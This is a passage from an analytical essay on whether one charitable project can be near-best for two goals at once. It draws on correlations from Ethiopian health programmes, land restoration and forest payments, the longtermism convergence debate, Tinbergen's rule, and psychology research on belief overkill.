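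The relationship is also weak in smaller regions. In the Canadian province of Ontario, *Integrating carbon stocks and landscape connectivity for nature‐based climate solutions* (2023) compared how much carbon land stores with how well it connects wildlife habitats. The rank correlation was 0.074 for carbon in forests and 0.093 for carbon in soil. Both correlations are tiny, although the dataset is so large that they are very unlikely to be due to chance. If the normal model held, a correlation of 0.09 in a set of 100 sites would raise the best carbon site's chance of being near-best for connectivity from 10 percent to only about 14 percent.

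Protecting land for one purpose can help another even when the two are only weakly correlated. *Conservation Planning for Ecosystem Services* (2006) reports low correlations between biodiversity and ecosystem services, and little overlap between the top sites for each. Yet a network of reserves chosen only for biodiversity would still protect large supplies of ecosystem services, though less than a network designed to provide all the benefits. In *Conserving Critical Sites for Biodiversity Provides Disproportionate Benefits to People*, Larsen, Turner and Brooks (2012) estimated that top-priority sites for threatened species would do more for climate, fresh water and human cultural diversity than sites picked at random in the same countries. This is good evidence for a co-benefit, but a comparison with random sites doesn't show that these sites are among the best for any of those other goals.

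Large overlaps can also be less impressive than they sound. *Mapping the planet's critical natural assets* (2022) identifies the land most important for 12 local benefits and for two global ones, carbon storage and the moisture that plants return to the air. Over 80 percent of the land critical for the local benefits is also critical for the global ones. But the land critical for the global benefits covers about 38 percent of the earth's land, so we would expect about 38 percent of a random set of places to fall within it. The real overlap is roughly twice that, which is substantial, but being in the top 38 percent is a much weaker standard than being among the best. The overlap also varies widely between individual benefits. For example, only 5 percent of the land that matters most for protecting coasts is also critical for moisture.

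Strassburg, Iribarrem and colleagues (2020), in *Global priority areas for ecosystem restoration*, measured how much a plan designed for only one goal achieves on the other. They considered 2,870 million hectares of farmland and pasture that had once been natural habitat, and asked which 15 percent would be best to restore. They scored biodiversity by how many of 20,319 species of mammals, birds and amphibians would escape extinction, and climate by how much carbon dioxide the land would eventually absorb. The last row of the table follows from their comparison of targeted plans with a plan that restores 15 percent of every landscape.

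| Aim of the plan | Share of the greatest possible benefit for biodiversity | Share for climate |
|---|---|---|
| Biodiversity only | 100% | 73% |
| Climate only | 65% | 100% |
| Biodiversity and climate | 95% | 89% |
| Biodiversity, climate and low cost | 91% | 82% |
| Low cost only | 34% | 39% |
| None (spread evenly) | about 30% | about 42% |

The 73 percent figure is weaker evidence of near-strong convergence than it seems, because spreading the restoration evenly, without regard to either goal, would already achieve about 42 percent of the greatest possible climate benefit. The biodiversity and climate plans each get about half of the improvement that good planning could add for the other goal. In the normal model, a project chosen for one goal has an expected score on the other of r times the best score, so the results resemble a correlation of about 0.5. This comparison is rough, because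 species benefits in different places can't simply be added together, but it is the closest result in these datasets to the working figure we used earlier.

The plan designed for low cost does no better than spreading the work evenly, which suggests that cheap land is not especially good for either species or carbon. To save as many species as the biodiversity plan, it would have to restore 50 percent of all converted land instead of 15 percent. (The shares in the table are for equal areas rather than equal spending. The cheap plan costs about 40 percent as much per hectare as the most expensive one, so for equal money it would compare much better.)

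A donor who picks a single project can expect worse results, for two reasons. First, Strassburg and colleagues' plans each contain a huge number of sites, so those that are poor for climate are averaged with others that are good. Second, the plans differ more when they are more selective. When only 5 percent of the land can be restored, the worst plan for biodiversity achieves about a sixth of the biodiversity benefit of the best one, compared with about a third when the target is 15 percent.

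The joint plan, made by scoring every option on both goals, keeps 95 percent of the biodiversity benefit and 89 percent of the climate benefit. *Global synergies and trade-offs between multiple dimensions of biodiversity and ecosystem services* (2019) reports a similar pattern for pollination. Areas chosen only for biodiversity would leave pollination largely unprotected, while a joint plan would protect it with little loss for biodiversity. These planners could choose from all the land in the world, so their results don't show whether it is wise to combine goals inside one project.

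### Clean air and climate

Critics of Lewis cite climate and air pollution as a case of real convergence. Burning less coal helps with both, and they suggest that one of the best climate charities may also be among the best for clean air. Defenders of his argument accept that the two goals are related but point out that the best measures for each differ. For example, removing sulphur from diesel fuel greatly reduces air pollution but has little climate benefit.

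Replacing coal with gas helps with both goals, but unequally. By the defenders' rough figures, it cuts the harm from air pollution to about a fifteenth and greenhouse emissions to about half. Compared with a power source that has neither problem, gas is near the top for air quality and mediocre for climate. These figures are per unit of energy, so we can't use them to work out how close gas comes to the best option per dollar. Nobody in the debate offered a full list of measures scored on both goals.

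Meat substitutes have a similar problem. Someone who wants to reduce animal suffering will probably start by replacing chicken, because producing the same amount of meat takes far more chickens than cattle. Someone worried about the climate will start with beef, which has much higher emissions than chicken. Both could truthfully say that meat substitutes serve both goals, but they would fund different companies.

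A comparison from the same field supports the opposite conclusion. In a comment on Lewis's essay, a reader who had written a paper on climate policy argued that it would be suspicious if the best ways of reducing poverty were also the best ways of fighting climate change, and recommended that rich countries fund the two separately. The reader cited a randomised trial in Uganda that paid farmers to conserve their forests and prevented emissions for $0.46 per ton of carbon dioxide. The reader also gave an average cost of $13 per ton for preventing deforestation in Brazil, which they recommended as a specialised climate project. That is about 28 times the cost per ton of the Ugandan scheme, which also gave cash to farmers in a poor country. One trial's result may not hold on a larger scale, and a careful climate funder could find projects that do better than a national average. The trial's cost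 per ton also doesn't show whether the payments were an especially good way to reduce poverty. Still, the comparison is a reason not to assume that a project with two benefits must be second-rate at each.

### Whether vegan diets can top several lists

Lewis's original list of suspicious claims included one that a vegan diet is best for animals, the environment, health and taste. Commenters on his essay argued over this example and what it means for an option to be best. One objected that "vegan" describes a large class of diets. Under weak convergence, no single diet is likely to be best for both animals and the environment, but the class of vegan diets could easily contain the best diet for animals and a different diet that is best for the environment. The claim that vegan diets are best for both would then be true.

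Lewis agreed that his example didn't follow neatly from his general argument. If people divide diets into only a few types, it isn't very surprising for one type to be best for several goals, and if they divide them finely, a large class can contain many of the best diets. He still found the claim somewhat surprising, because there are many more ways to eat with animal products than without them, and because the claim covers four goals rather than two.

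The more unrelated goals there are, the less likely it is that the best diet for every one of them is vegan. Suppose a fifth of all possible diets are vegan. The chance that the best diets for two goals are both vegan is 1 in 25, and for four goals it is 1 in 625. The chance that a single vegan diet is best for all four goals is much lower, because the best diet for each goal could be a different vegan diet.

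The goals may well be related. Another commenter recalled an argument that several benefits of vegan diets have one cause, which is that animals evolved to avoid being eaten. This makes them inefficient at producing food. They spend much of the energy in their feed on moving and thinking rather than growing edible flesh, so they need more land and water than plants do and cause more emissions. They also suffer when farmers raise them for food, because they evolved to avoid such treatment. If this is right, it would be no great coincidence for vegan diets to do well for both animals and the environment. The commenter added that health and taste don't clearly follow from the same fact.

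Lewis's judgement was similar. He thought the case for animals was clear and expected the same for the environment. But he suspected that the healthiest diet would include some animal products, and was "pretty confident" that the tastiest would. Neither side cited data on diets. The dispute still narrowed the claim from four goals to two, because the commenter had named a cause that others could check against each goal.

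Public health programmes in Ethiopia could, as a class, be among the best for both saving lives and preventing poverty, because the class includes measles vaccines, which do well at saving lives, and caesarean sections, which do well at preventing poverty. But Eleanor has to fund particular programmes. If she took the claim about the class as a reason to fund measles vaccines to prevent poverty, she would be choosing the worst of the nine interventions for that purpose.

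### From measured goals to catastrophic risks

The average of these correlations shouldn't be treated as typical, because the researchers didn't choose their pairs of goals at random. Economists study saving lives and preventing poverty together because governments want to do both. Conservationists compare species with carbon because carbon might bring in money for conservation. Researchers rarely collect data on pairs with no obvious connection, such as the arts and human welfare.

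Most of the pairs also have a causal link, which can make the two scores rise together or move apart. Trees store carbon and provide habitat for animals, so those two scores rise together. In Ethiopia, prevention saves lives cheaply but tends to involve diseases with small bills, so it does less well at protecting households from medical costs. Part of that result also comes from the model. Verguet and colleagues lacked detailed data on what patients pay, so they assumed that everyone paid 34 percent of the cost of treatment, which meant that expensive treatments always produced large household bills.

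Errors in measurement make correlations look weaker than they are. If a share a of the variation in the first set of scores reflects real differences between options, and a share b in the second, then

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{ab}$$

as long as the errors are unrelated to each other and to the true scores. If half the variation in each set is noise, a true correlation of 0.5 will appear as 0.25. Some of the weak relationships on land could therefore be stronger in reality, though even a correction of that size would raise the higher Ontario figure only from 0.09 to about 0.19.

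Errors that affect both scores can have the opposite effect. Both Ethiopian scores divide by the programme's cost, so underestimating that cost makes a programme look better for both health and poverty, which pushes the correlation upward. The observed correlation was negative, so neither kind of error is likely to explain it, although with nine programmes almost any correlation is uncertain.

For nuclear war or a catastrophe caused by AI, nobody can make even these imperfect measurements. We can't count the nuclear wars that a crisis hotline prevented and divide by its budget, so we have no set of projects scored on both goals from which to calculate a correlation. Borrowing a correlation from other fields doesn't help much, because the measured ones range from about −0.5 in Ethiopia to something like 0.5 for restored land. In the normal model with 100 options, the chance that the best project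 for one goal is near-best for the other would then range from well under 1 percent to about 50 percent.

One critic of Lewis argues that this lack of evidence should make us more willing to rely on good results elsewhere. If a project is clearly among the best for one goal and probably among the best for a second, we should presume that it does well on a related third, especially when every project aimed directly at the third is speculative. This argument has some merit, and Lewis himself makes an exception for goals that are very hard to measure. But the presumption is reliable only if projects that do well on one goal tend to do well on the other, and in these datasets that relationship is sometimes close to zero or negative. Someone who applied the critic's rule to the measles vaccine, which has an excellent record of saving lives, would have expected it to do well on poverty too. Data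 on household bills in Ethiopia could correct that mistake, but a similar mistake about catastrophic risks could last indefinitely because no such data will arrive.

We can also ask of other projects which feature makes them good for the first goal, and how that feature affects the second. Caesareans were strong on both goals because the need for one brings a high risk of death and a large bill. The measles vaccine owed much of its success at saving lives to its low price and the deadliness of the disease, but it was almost useless against poverty because measles was cheap to treat. For a project on nuclear risk, we can try to name the equivalent feature, such as fewer false alarms or more trust between two governments, and check whether it would affect any plausible route to an AI catastrophe. This won't give us a correlation, but it can show when a claimed second benefit depends on something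 other than what made the project good for the first goal.

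## Two defences of projects that serve two causes

Data on health, land and energy show that two goals sometimes overlap a great deal and sometimes conflict. Oliver can therefore defend the opera in two ways. He can argue that the arts and human welfare overlap because something makes the same project good for both. Or he can concede that the opera is not the best project for either goal, but argue that it is the best choice for someone who cares about both.

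### Where real overlap comes from

Two harms can share a cause. A project that removes that cause reduces both harms, and this should not arouse suspicion. War between great powers, for example, might be a shared cause of nuclear and AI catastrophe.

But a bottleneck can matter much more for one harm than for the other. Suppose poor planning by governments accounts for 60 percent of the deaths from one kind of disaster and 5 percent of the deaths from another. A project that eliminates a tenth of the poor planning prevents 6 percent of the first group of deaths and 0.5 percent of the second. If a direct project could prevent 2 percent of the second group for the same money, the planning project's share of best for that disaster is only a quarter, even though its supporters are right that the two disasters have a common cause.

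Costs can also produce overlap. A project's score for each goal is its benefit divided by its cost, and the cost is the same for both goals, so a cheap or well-run project does better per dollar on everything. Suppose that the logarithms of the two benefits are unrelated across the option set, each with variance a, and that the logarithm of cost is unrelated to either and has variance c. On a log scale, dividing by cost becomes subtracting it, so each score has variance a + c. The two scores have only the cost in common, which gives them a covariance of c. The correlation between them is therefore

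$$r = \frac{c}{a+c}$$

If costs vary as much as benefits do, the correlation is 0.5, even though a project's benefit for one goal doesn't help predict its benefit for the other. The best of 100 projects for one goal would then have about an even chance of being near-best for the other. A cheap project really does give Eleanor more of both benefits for her money, so she shouldn't dismiss the correlation as an artefact of dividing two quantities by the same third one, as statisticians often do with correlations of this kind.

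The formula assumes that cheap projects do as much as expensive ones. If a project that costs twice as much also does twice as much for both goals, the extra cost and benefit cancel out and create no overlap. Good management can also raise a project's rank only so far. In the earlier example, where one standard deviation multiplies the benefit by 2.7, halving the cost of an average project raises it by 0.7 standard deviations on every goal, which puts it in about the top quarter, well short of the top tenth. The measles vaccine in Ethiopia cost about $1 per child and was still the worst of the nine interventions for preventing poverty.

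The remaining source of overlap concerns what we can know rather than what projects do. When a project's effect on the second goal is very hard to measure, its performance on the first may be a better guide than a direct estimate. Lewis accepts this, provided that our estimates of performance on the first goal correlate more closely with the true effect on the second than our direct estimates do. He adds that we may be able to combine the two kinds of estimate.

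For example, suppose that direct estimates of how much projects reduce some catastrophe have a correlation of only 0.2 with the truth, while a proxy has a correlation of 0.5 with the real effect and our estimates of the proxy have a correlation of 0.7 with its true value. Estimates of the proxy then have a correlation of 0.35 with the real effect, which makes them a better guide than direct estimates. Of 100 projects, the one that looks best on the proxy has an expected score of 0.88 for reducing the catastrophe, compared with 0.50 for the one that looks best on direct estimates. If the errors in the two kinds of estimate are unrelated, combining them raises the correlation to 0.39. But if the proxy's correlation with the real effect is 0.25 instead of 0.5, estimates of the proxy have a correlation of only 0.175 with the real effect, and direct estimates are better.

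So the proxy argument depends on a correlation that we have to know or guess. Measuring it would take good data on the second goal, and people use proxies because they lack that data. A historical correlation can also mislead. Rich cities have more opera houses than poor ones, but building an opera house won't make a city rich. Shulman (2013), in *What proxies to use for flow-through effects?*, lists possible proxies for the long-run effects of charity and warns that deliberately raising one of them may break its correlation with the others. *Against proxy* connects such problems with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target.

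Lewis's main reply is that people who use the proxy argument rarely ask which proxy is best. Even if the best way to improve the far future is to improve something correlated with it, that could be animal welfare, global poverty, scientific progress or the quality of government. He knew of only one piece of work that tried to compare the candidates. Almost everyone who thought reducing poverty was the best proxy already worked on poverty, and the same was true for animal welfare.

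A comparison would be difficult. *Five ways to handle flow-through effects* suggests measuring proxies and linking them causally to particular interventions. This would be better grounded than guesswork, but it would be slow and expensive, and might be impossible for many questions. A charity's good record also doesn't make its indirect effects any less speculative. *Are GiveWell top charities too speculative?* makes this point about the Against Malaria Foundation, whose long-term effects could be very good or very bad. The essay leans slightly towards good, but warns that optimism can easily distort such a judgement.

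### Near-term and long-term causes

The fullest debate about real overlap between causes concerns longtermism, the view that we should often do what is best for the long-term future because it could be so large. If the same projects are also best for people alive now, longtermists and their critics can fund the same things.

Thorstad (2021), in *The scope of longtermism*, describes a convergence thesis, on which the project that does the most good in the short term will often be near-best for the distant future too. He tentatively suggests that near-best might mean at least 0.9 of the greatest expected benefit available. This standard is much harder to meet than a place in the top tenth. With 100 projects, a correlation of 0.5 and the same 2.7-fold differences as before, the best project for one goal has about an even chance of being in the top tenth for the other, but only about a 13 percent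 chance of achieving 0.9 of the greatest benefit.

Thorstad doesn't defend the thesis, and notes that most of the examples longtermists use are not near-best in the short term. His own example is the Space Guard Survey, which spent $70 million mapping about 95 percent of the near-earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide. An asteroid that size hits the earth about once every 600,000 years. The survey may have been an excellent use of the money for humanity's long-term future, but anyone who cared only about the next few decades could have found much better uses for it.

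*Convergence thesis between longtermism and neartermism*, a post on the EA Forum, gives ten arguments for overlap between the two, all of which its writer calls weak. The writer, who had worked on UK government policy, claimed only that convergence wouldn't be surprising or suspicious. One argument is that catastrophes threaten people alive today. The writer used the philosopher Toby Ord's figure of a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe this century. If that figure is right, the risk each year is about one in 600, or about 32 times a person's average chance of dying from malaria.

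A commenter pointed out that Ord's figure also covers events that wouldn't kill everyone, such as a permanent collapse of civilisation. Another raised a more important objection, doubting that anyone could reduce the risk cheaply enough to compete with bed nets if only present lives count. For a risk 32 times as large to be a better target, the percentage by which a dollar reduces it must be more than 1/32 of the percentage by which a dollar reduces malaria deaths. The post doesn't estimate that percentage.

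The writer next argues that the best projects for any purpose may come from the small group that we can test, because most attempts to do good fail and people find out only when they can measure results quickly. The commenter who had doubted the malaria comparison replied that we can't infer from short-term results whether the long-term effects are large or small, or even good or bad. The writer agreed that convergence depends on how much evidence we demand. If we demand something like randomised trials, probably no work on existential risk will qualify, and near-term and long-term priorities will almost certainly converge, but mainly because so few projects remain to choose from.

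The argument about planning is stronger. The writer invites readers to make the best possible plan for the next trillion years, then for the next hundred billion, and so on down to a century, and expects the plan to stay the same for most of the exercise. Planners seldom go into detail beyond 10 to 25 years. Someone who cares only about people alive today still has most of their lives to consider after that and, like a longtermist, will want to leave the decision-makers of 2050 well prepared. The ability of future institutions to cope with whatever happens is therefore a plausible shared bottleneck, but the commenter expected the two to disagree about which abilities those institutions need. The exercise also compares a plan for a century with a plan for a trillion years, so it doesn't show that a charity which saves lives this year is a good choice for either.

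Projects said to serve both causes include economic growth and better decision-making in institutions. Commenters objected that these could make the long-term future worse. Growth may speed up dangerous technology, including AI, more than it speeds up safety. Better forecasting helps an institution achieve its aims, whether they are good or bad. A bottleneck on useful action can therefore also be a bottleneck on harmful action, in which case removing it has a large effect on the second cause, but possibly a harmful one. The writer replied that well-run governments are better at diplomacy and at avoiding financial crises, and that policy workers can choose which institutions to improve.

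After reading the objections, the writer added an eleventh argument, this one from experience. Charity Entrepreneurship, which starts new charities, had given a very high rank among its near-term policy ideas to helping governments plan for risks such as pandemics, and longtermists favour the same work. This is better evidence than most of the ten arguments because the ranking came from a search for near-term benefits. However, it is only one example, and it was chosen by a supporter of convergence.

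The writer also admitted that the case felt "a bit contrived" and that someone could probably assemble just as many weak arguments for divergence. Many weak arguments can add up to a strong one, but only if people have searched equally hard for arguments on the other side. The most useful concession was that the answer may differ from person to person. A programmer might do AI safety research if they were a longtermist and earn a high salary to donate if they weren't, while a government official might try to improve the same institution either way. The official has fewer options, so it is less surprising if one of them is best on both views.

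### Good value without being best at either

Oliver's other defence doesn't need any unusual overlap. Suppose a donor cares about both nuclear and AI risk and is considering a project that reduces both. Let v<sub>N</sub> be the value of a dollar given to the best nuclear project and v<sub>A</sub> the value of a dollar given to the best AI project, both in the same units. If s<sub>N</sub> and s<sub>A</sub> are the joint project's shares of best, its value per dollar is the weighted sum of the two. With constant returns, meaning that each extra dollar does as much good as the one before, it is a better purchase than either specialist if

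$$s_N v_N + s_A v_A > \max(v_N, v_A)$$

This assumes that each specialist does nothing for the other cause. If the two specialists are equally valuable, the joint project is better than either whenever its shares add up to more than 1. With shares of 0.6 and 0.5, it is 10 percent better. The donor should then fund it, even though it is neither the best nuclear project nor the best AI project.

If the best AI project is worth ten times as much as the best nuclear project, the test becomes s<sub>A</sub> + s<sub>N</sub>/10 > 1, and the same joint project scores only 0.56. Even the best project for nuclear risk would need an AI share above 0.9 to pass. The table gives values per dollar, with the best nuclear project's nuclear benefit set to 1.

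| Project | Nuclear share | AI share | Value if the causes are equal | Value if AI is worth ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best nuclear project, no AI benefit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Best nuclear project, small AI benefit | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 2 |
| Joint project | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 5.6 |
| Best AI project, no nuclear benefit | 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 |

In the second row, AI work is worth ten times as much as nuclear work, so a claimed AI share of only 0.1 doubles the total value of the best nuclear project. The best AI project is still five times as good, but the claim changes how the nuclear project compares with everything else, including other nuclear projects. A mediocre project with a nuclear share of 0.6 and a claimed AI share of 0.1 would be worth 1.6, more than the best nuclear project without an AI benefit. If its true AI share were 0.01, it would be worth only 0.7, less than that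 project. Evidence about AI risk is so weak that it will often be hard to tell a share of 0.1 from a share of 0.01, so an unsupported guess could decide which nuclear projects get funded.

Most specialist projects have some effect on the other cause, and a fair comparison includes it. If the causes were equally valuable and each specialist project had a share of 0.2 for the other cause, it would be worth 1.2, more than the joint project's 1.1.

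The data on land restoration include these side effects. If the greatest possible benefits for the two goals are equally valuable, adding each plan's two shares gives 1.84 for the joint plan, 1.73 for the biodiversity plan and 1.65 for the climate plan. The joint plan remains the best of the three unless one goal's greatest possible benefit is worth about three times the other's.

The Ethiopian programmes give the opposite result. The two shares add up to 1.38 for caesareans and 1.06 for the measles vaccine. But adding the shares treats the 367 deaths that the vaccine averts per $100,000 as equal in value to the 98 cases of poverty that caesareans avert. That values preventing a death at about a quarter of preventing a case of poverty, which hardly anyone would accept. The vaccine is the better purchase if preventing a death is worth more than preventing about 0.4 cases of poverty. A sum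 of shares therefore means little without a stated value for each of the two best projects.

The joint project's chances also depend on how much projects differ. In the lognormal model with 100 projects and a correlation of 0.5, the best all-rounder typically has a share of about 0.7 for each goal, for a total of 1.4. Each specialist typically totals about 1.3, including its side benefit. If projects differ more, so that one standard deviation multiplies the benefit by 7.4, the all-rounder's shares fall to about 0.5 each, and its total of 1.01 is below the specialist's 1.08. The all-rounder loses its lead because it is usually second-best for both goals, and larger gaps between projects reduce a second-best project's share.

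When returns diminish, the joint project has to beat only the projects that still need money. The convergence post makes this point about large funders, who should consider where their last dollar goes rather than their first. A joint project worth 0.8 is a poor choice while a specialist project worth 1 can use more money. It becomes a good choice once the specialist projects have all they need and their next-best uses of money are worth 0.7.

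### The case for separate projects

In the comments on Lewis's essay, Hauke Hillebrandt compared the warning about convergence to the economist Jan Tinbergen's rule that a government needs at least as many independent policy instruments as it has independent targets. Economists normally take a government's policies as known and calculate the results. Tinbergen (1952), in *Interdependence and Consistency of Economic Policies*, instead took the desired results as given and solved for the policies. The rule follows because a set of equations generally has a solution for any targets we choose only if it has at least as many unknowns as equations.

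Suppose a government wants exactly 10 units of forest protection and 10 units of extra income for the poor. It has one programme, which provides 3 units of forest protection and 1 of income per million dollars. No budget will hit both targets, because the programme always provides three times as much forest protection as income. If the government adds a second programme that provides 1 unit of forest protection and 3 of income per million dollars, it can spend $2.5 million on each and get exactly 10 units of both.

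Both programmes in this example serve both goals, so the rule doesn't require a separate project for each goal, though people often read it that way. The programmes only have to serve the goals in different proportions. Acocella, Di Bartolomeo and Hughes Hallett (2011) explain in *The theory of economic policy* that having enough instruments doesn't help if they can't produce separate effects. For example, a second programme that also gave three units of forest for each unit of income would add nothing.

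The rule also applies only to fixed targets. Acocella and colleagues describe how another economist, Henri Theil, dropped that assumption by having the policymaker state how much each result is worth and then use the available instruments to get the greatest total value. This approach has a solution even when there are more goals than instruments. Most donors are like Theil's policymaker, since they want as much of each benefit as they can get rather than an exact quantity. The combined-value test is a simple version of Theil's approach, so Tinbergen's rule doesn't refute it.

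Hillebrandt, the reader who wanted rich countries to fund climate and poverty projects separately, had a more practical argument. Governments sometimes give aid for gas power plants while they are also trying to cut emissions. Hillebrandt thought this might be right even though it looks incoherent, because poor countries need energy to develop and the alternative is often coal. A separate climate budget could then pay for conserving rainforest in Brazil. Norway had pledged up to $1 billion for this, and the results can be checked by satellite.

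His general reason was that optimising for several objectives is harder than optimising for one. He had applied this to his own work at Let's Fund, where he gave less priority to crowdfunding after concluding that he was trying both to move money to good causes and to do research. This is a good argument about running an organisation, where each extra goal takes up staff time and makes it harder to tell whether the work is succeeding. It is a weaker argument about choosing from a list, because once someone has scored every option on both goals, adding up the scores takes little effort, as the land restoration plans show.

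### Two goals in one payment

The forest payments in Uganda, which Hillebrandt mentioned as a project with two benefits, show in more detail where goals conflict. Jayachandran (2022) analyses what appears to be the same trial in *The Inherent Trade-Off Between the Environmental and Anti-Poverty Goals*, an article on payments for ecosystem services. Programmes of this kind pay landowners to protect something that benefits other people, such as a forest. She divides each payment into the part that compensates the owner for lost income and the part that leaves the owner better off.

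Suppose a farmer could earn $20 a year from a hectare by cutting trees, and a programme offers $28 to leave them standing. The first $20 replaces the lost income and the other $8 is a gain. Someone who cared only about the forest would offer $20 and spend the $8 on another farmer's trees. Someone who cared only about poverty would give the whole $28 with no conditions. Against those alternatives, the programme's share of best is 20/28 for forests and 8/28 for poverty. The shares add up to 1 for any payment above the farmer's lost income, because each dollar is either compensation or gain. If the best result for each cause is equally valuable, the joint programme only ties with the specialists, and it does worse if forest owners are not among the poorest people.

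The trial included 1,099 forest owners in 121 villages and offered $28 a year per hectare in 60 of those villages. Over two years, about 28 percent of eligible households joined and complied, and each paid village kept an average of 5.5 more hectares of forest than it would have without the payments. There was no strong evidence that participants as a whole became better off. Jayachandran then used the villages without payments to predict how much each household would have earned from its trees. Among households with low predicted earnings, those in the paid villages placed themselves higher on a nine-step income ladder, at 4.12 compared with 3.72. Among households with high predicted earnings, the payments made no clear difference. The people who gained were therefore mostly those who had little to give up, which fits the theory, although this analysis measured income only by where people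 placed themselves on the ladder.

*Only One Tree from Each Seed?* (Alix-Garcia, Sims and Yañez-Pagans, 2015) found the same tension across Mexico by comparing landowners in a federal programme with rejected applicants. Payments reduced the expected loss of land cover by 40 to 51 percent and reduced poverty slightly. The environmental gains were larger where poverty was low, and households gained more where the forest was in less danger. So a government that wanted only to save forest would spend the money in different places from one that wanted only to help poor families. *Fighting Poverty by Protecting the Environment Through Payment for Ecosystem Services* reports that, in the mainstream theory of such schemes, the two goals should be kept apart to avoid "overloading" one programme.

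Separate projects are therefore better when each goal calls for a different choice about the same thing, such as the size of a payment or where it goes. They are also better when one cause is worth much more than the other, or when the specialists are far better than everything else. A joint project is better when choices made for the first goal produce the second benefit at no extra cost. The Ugandan programme has such a benefit. Officials can't observe how much each farmer would lose, so they offer everyone the same rate, and even a programme designed only to save forest will leave some farmers better off, which is a bonus for anyone who also cares about poverty. If officials raise the rate further to help the farmers, they are spending money that could have protected more forest.

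Jayachandran suggests letting different funders pay for different benefits. Companies that buy carbon credits could cover the compensation, and an aid agency could cover the gains to farmers. The same arrangement could work for a joint project on nuclear and AI risk with shares of 0.6 and 0.5. If a nuclear funder pays 55 cents of each dollar and an AI funder pays 45, each gets more for its own cause than the same money would buy from the best specialist in that cause. This is true even if AI work is worth ten times as much, as long as neither funder would move its money to the other's cause. A single donor who accepts that valuation and can choose either cause should give the whole dollar to the AI specialist.

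## How a favoured project gathers extra reasons

The case for suspicion depends partly on the claim that people who favour a project tend to find further reasons for it, whether or not those reasons are good. Psychologists and political scientists have tested versions of this claim, though mostly on political opinions rather than charitable projects.

### The test-ban debate

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Robert Jervis described the debate over a nuclear test ban. Supporters believed that testing seriously endangered health, would not lead to much better weapons and increased international tension. Opponents usually disagreed on all three points. But the health risks of a test have nothing to do with its military value, so we would expect many people to think that tests were dangerous but useful, or harmless but pointless. If people had judged each question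 separately and were equally likely to reach either answer, only one in four would have reached three answers that favoured the same policy.

Jervis used the term "belief overkill" for the way people who lean towards a policy bring their other beliefs into line until none of them counts against it. His later paper *War and Misperception* (1988) gives an example from decisions to go to war. Leaders who see no diplomatic solution and expect their military position to get worse may exaggerate their chances of winning a war now, because otherwise they would have to admit they have no good options. Not all leaders do this. Japan attacked Russia in 1904 even though its army put the chance of victory at only fifty-fifty and its navy expected to lose half its ships.

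The test-ban debate doesn't prove that anyone's beliefs had changed. People arguing in public have a reason to present every point in their favour and leave out the rest, and some may have relied on the same experts for all three answers. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to compare what the same people believe in different circumstances.

### An experiment with invented candidates

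The psychologist Jonathan Baron describes a similar pattern among American voters in *Belief-Overkill in Political Judgments* (2009). In a 1972 survey, people's views on abortion had almost no correlation with whether they thought the government should guarantee jobs (−0.025). By 2004 the correlation was 0.119, with opponents of abortion more likely to oppose government help. The correlation between opposing abortion and being a Republican rose from −0.05 to 0.19. Baron suggests that people who joined the Republicans because of abortion came to accept the party's economic views too. People changing parties could explain the second increase but not the first, because the first correlation is between two opinions. However, different people took part in each survey, so the results can't show that any individual changed their mind.

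Baron then ran an experiment. Shortly after the 2004 election, he paid 171 members of an online panel $4 each to judge 36 pairs of invented candidates. The candidates in each pair disagreed on one moral issue, such as abortion or stem-cell research, and one other issue, such as taxes on high incomes or fuel standards for cars. One candidate was conservative on the moral issue and liberal on the other issue, and the rival was the reverse. Subjects said which candidate they preferred and then rated, on a five-point scale, how each issue affected their preference.

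The 36 pairs matched each of six moral issues with each of six others. This let Baron test whether subjects' views on abortion, for example, affected how they rated a candidate's position on taxes. Some people might give the same answer twice in a row, which would create a false link, so he measured their views on abortion from the five other pairs in which it appeared.

A one-point difference in subjects' views on the moral issue went with a 0.094-point difference in their ratings of the other issue. In the opposite direction the figure was only 0.011, which was of borderline statistical significance. Even a move from one end of the scale to the other on the moral issue would be expected to change someone's rating of the other issue by only about 0.4 points.

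Occasionally a subject counted a position as a strength in one candidate after treating it as a weakness in others. When subjects strongly favoured a candidate, 83 percent of these reversals were in that candidate's favour, as belief overkill would predict. But such reversals made up only 3 percent of all cases.

Baron designed every pair so that each candidate held one position associated with each party. A loyal supporter of either party should therefore have found something to dislike in both candidates every time. On average, though, subjects reported that the two issues favoured different candidates in only a third of the pairs. The rate varied greatly between subjects, with a quarter reporting a conflict in 7 percent of pairs or fewer and another quarter in 56 percent or more. Those who reported fewer conflicts tended to show more belief overkill, although this was clear only after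 Baron allowed for how quickly they had worked.

Baron concludes that there is strong evidence for the effect, but that it is small and many subjects didn't show it. His subjects had known the candidates for only a few seconds, so the effect could be larger for someone who has spent ten years on a project. But they lost nothing by answering carelessly, while someone deciding where to work has good reason to think harder.

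### Moral views and beliefs about facts

In *What Dilemma?* (2013), Brittany Liu and Peter Ditto tested whether people adjust their factual beliefs to fit their moral views. They surveyed more than 1,500 people about capital punishment, embryonic stem-cell research, harsh interrogation and teaching high school students about condoms. They asked how right or wrong each practice was regardless of its consequences, and then what people believed about its costs and benefits. For all four practices, people who thought the practice was more immoral in itself also expected it to have fewer benefits and greater costs.

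The same pattern appeared in responses to an imaginary case in which a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone pushes a large man off a bridge into its path. People who thought pushing him was wrong also gave him a lower chance of stopping the trolley and expected him to suffer more pain. Many avoided the dilemma by concluding that pushing him probably wouldn't work, when they could have said that it would work but would still be wrong.

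One innocent explanation for these correlations is that people's factual beliefs shape their moral views. Some people, for example, may oppose the death penalty because they think it doesn't deter crime. Liu and Ditto had asked about morality regardless of consequences, but people may not be able to separate the two completely. *Moral Coherence Processes and Denial of Moral Complexity*, a later chapter by Liu, Sean Wojcik and Ditto, describes this objection and the experiment meant to answer it.

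Participants gave their moral and factual beliefs about capital punishment before and after reading an essay arguing either that the death penalty is morally right or that it is morally wrong. Neither essay covered deterrence, wrongful convictions or any other practical effect. The essays changed people's moral views, and their factual beliefs moved in the same direction. Those who read that the death penalty is wrong became more likely to think that it kills innocent people and fails to prevent crime, while those who read that it is right moved the other way. Both groups now had an additional reason for their view, although they had learned nothing about how well the death penalty works.

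Barron, Becker and Huck found a related result in a larger experiment, whose plan they had registered in advance. In a nationally representative sample of over 1,800 Americans, getting people to think about their values changed their factual beliefs. The effect depended on people's existing political leanings, and it widened the gap between the two sides' beliefs.
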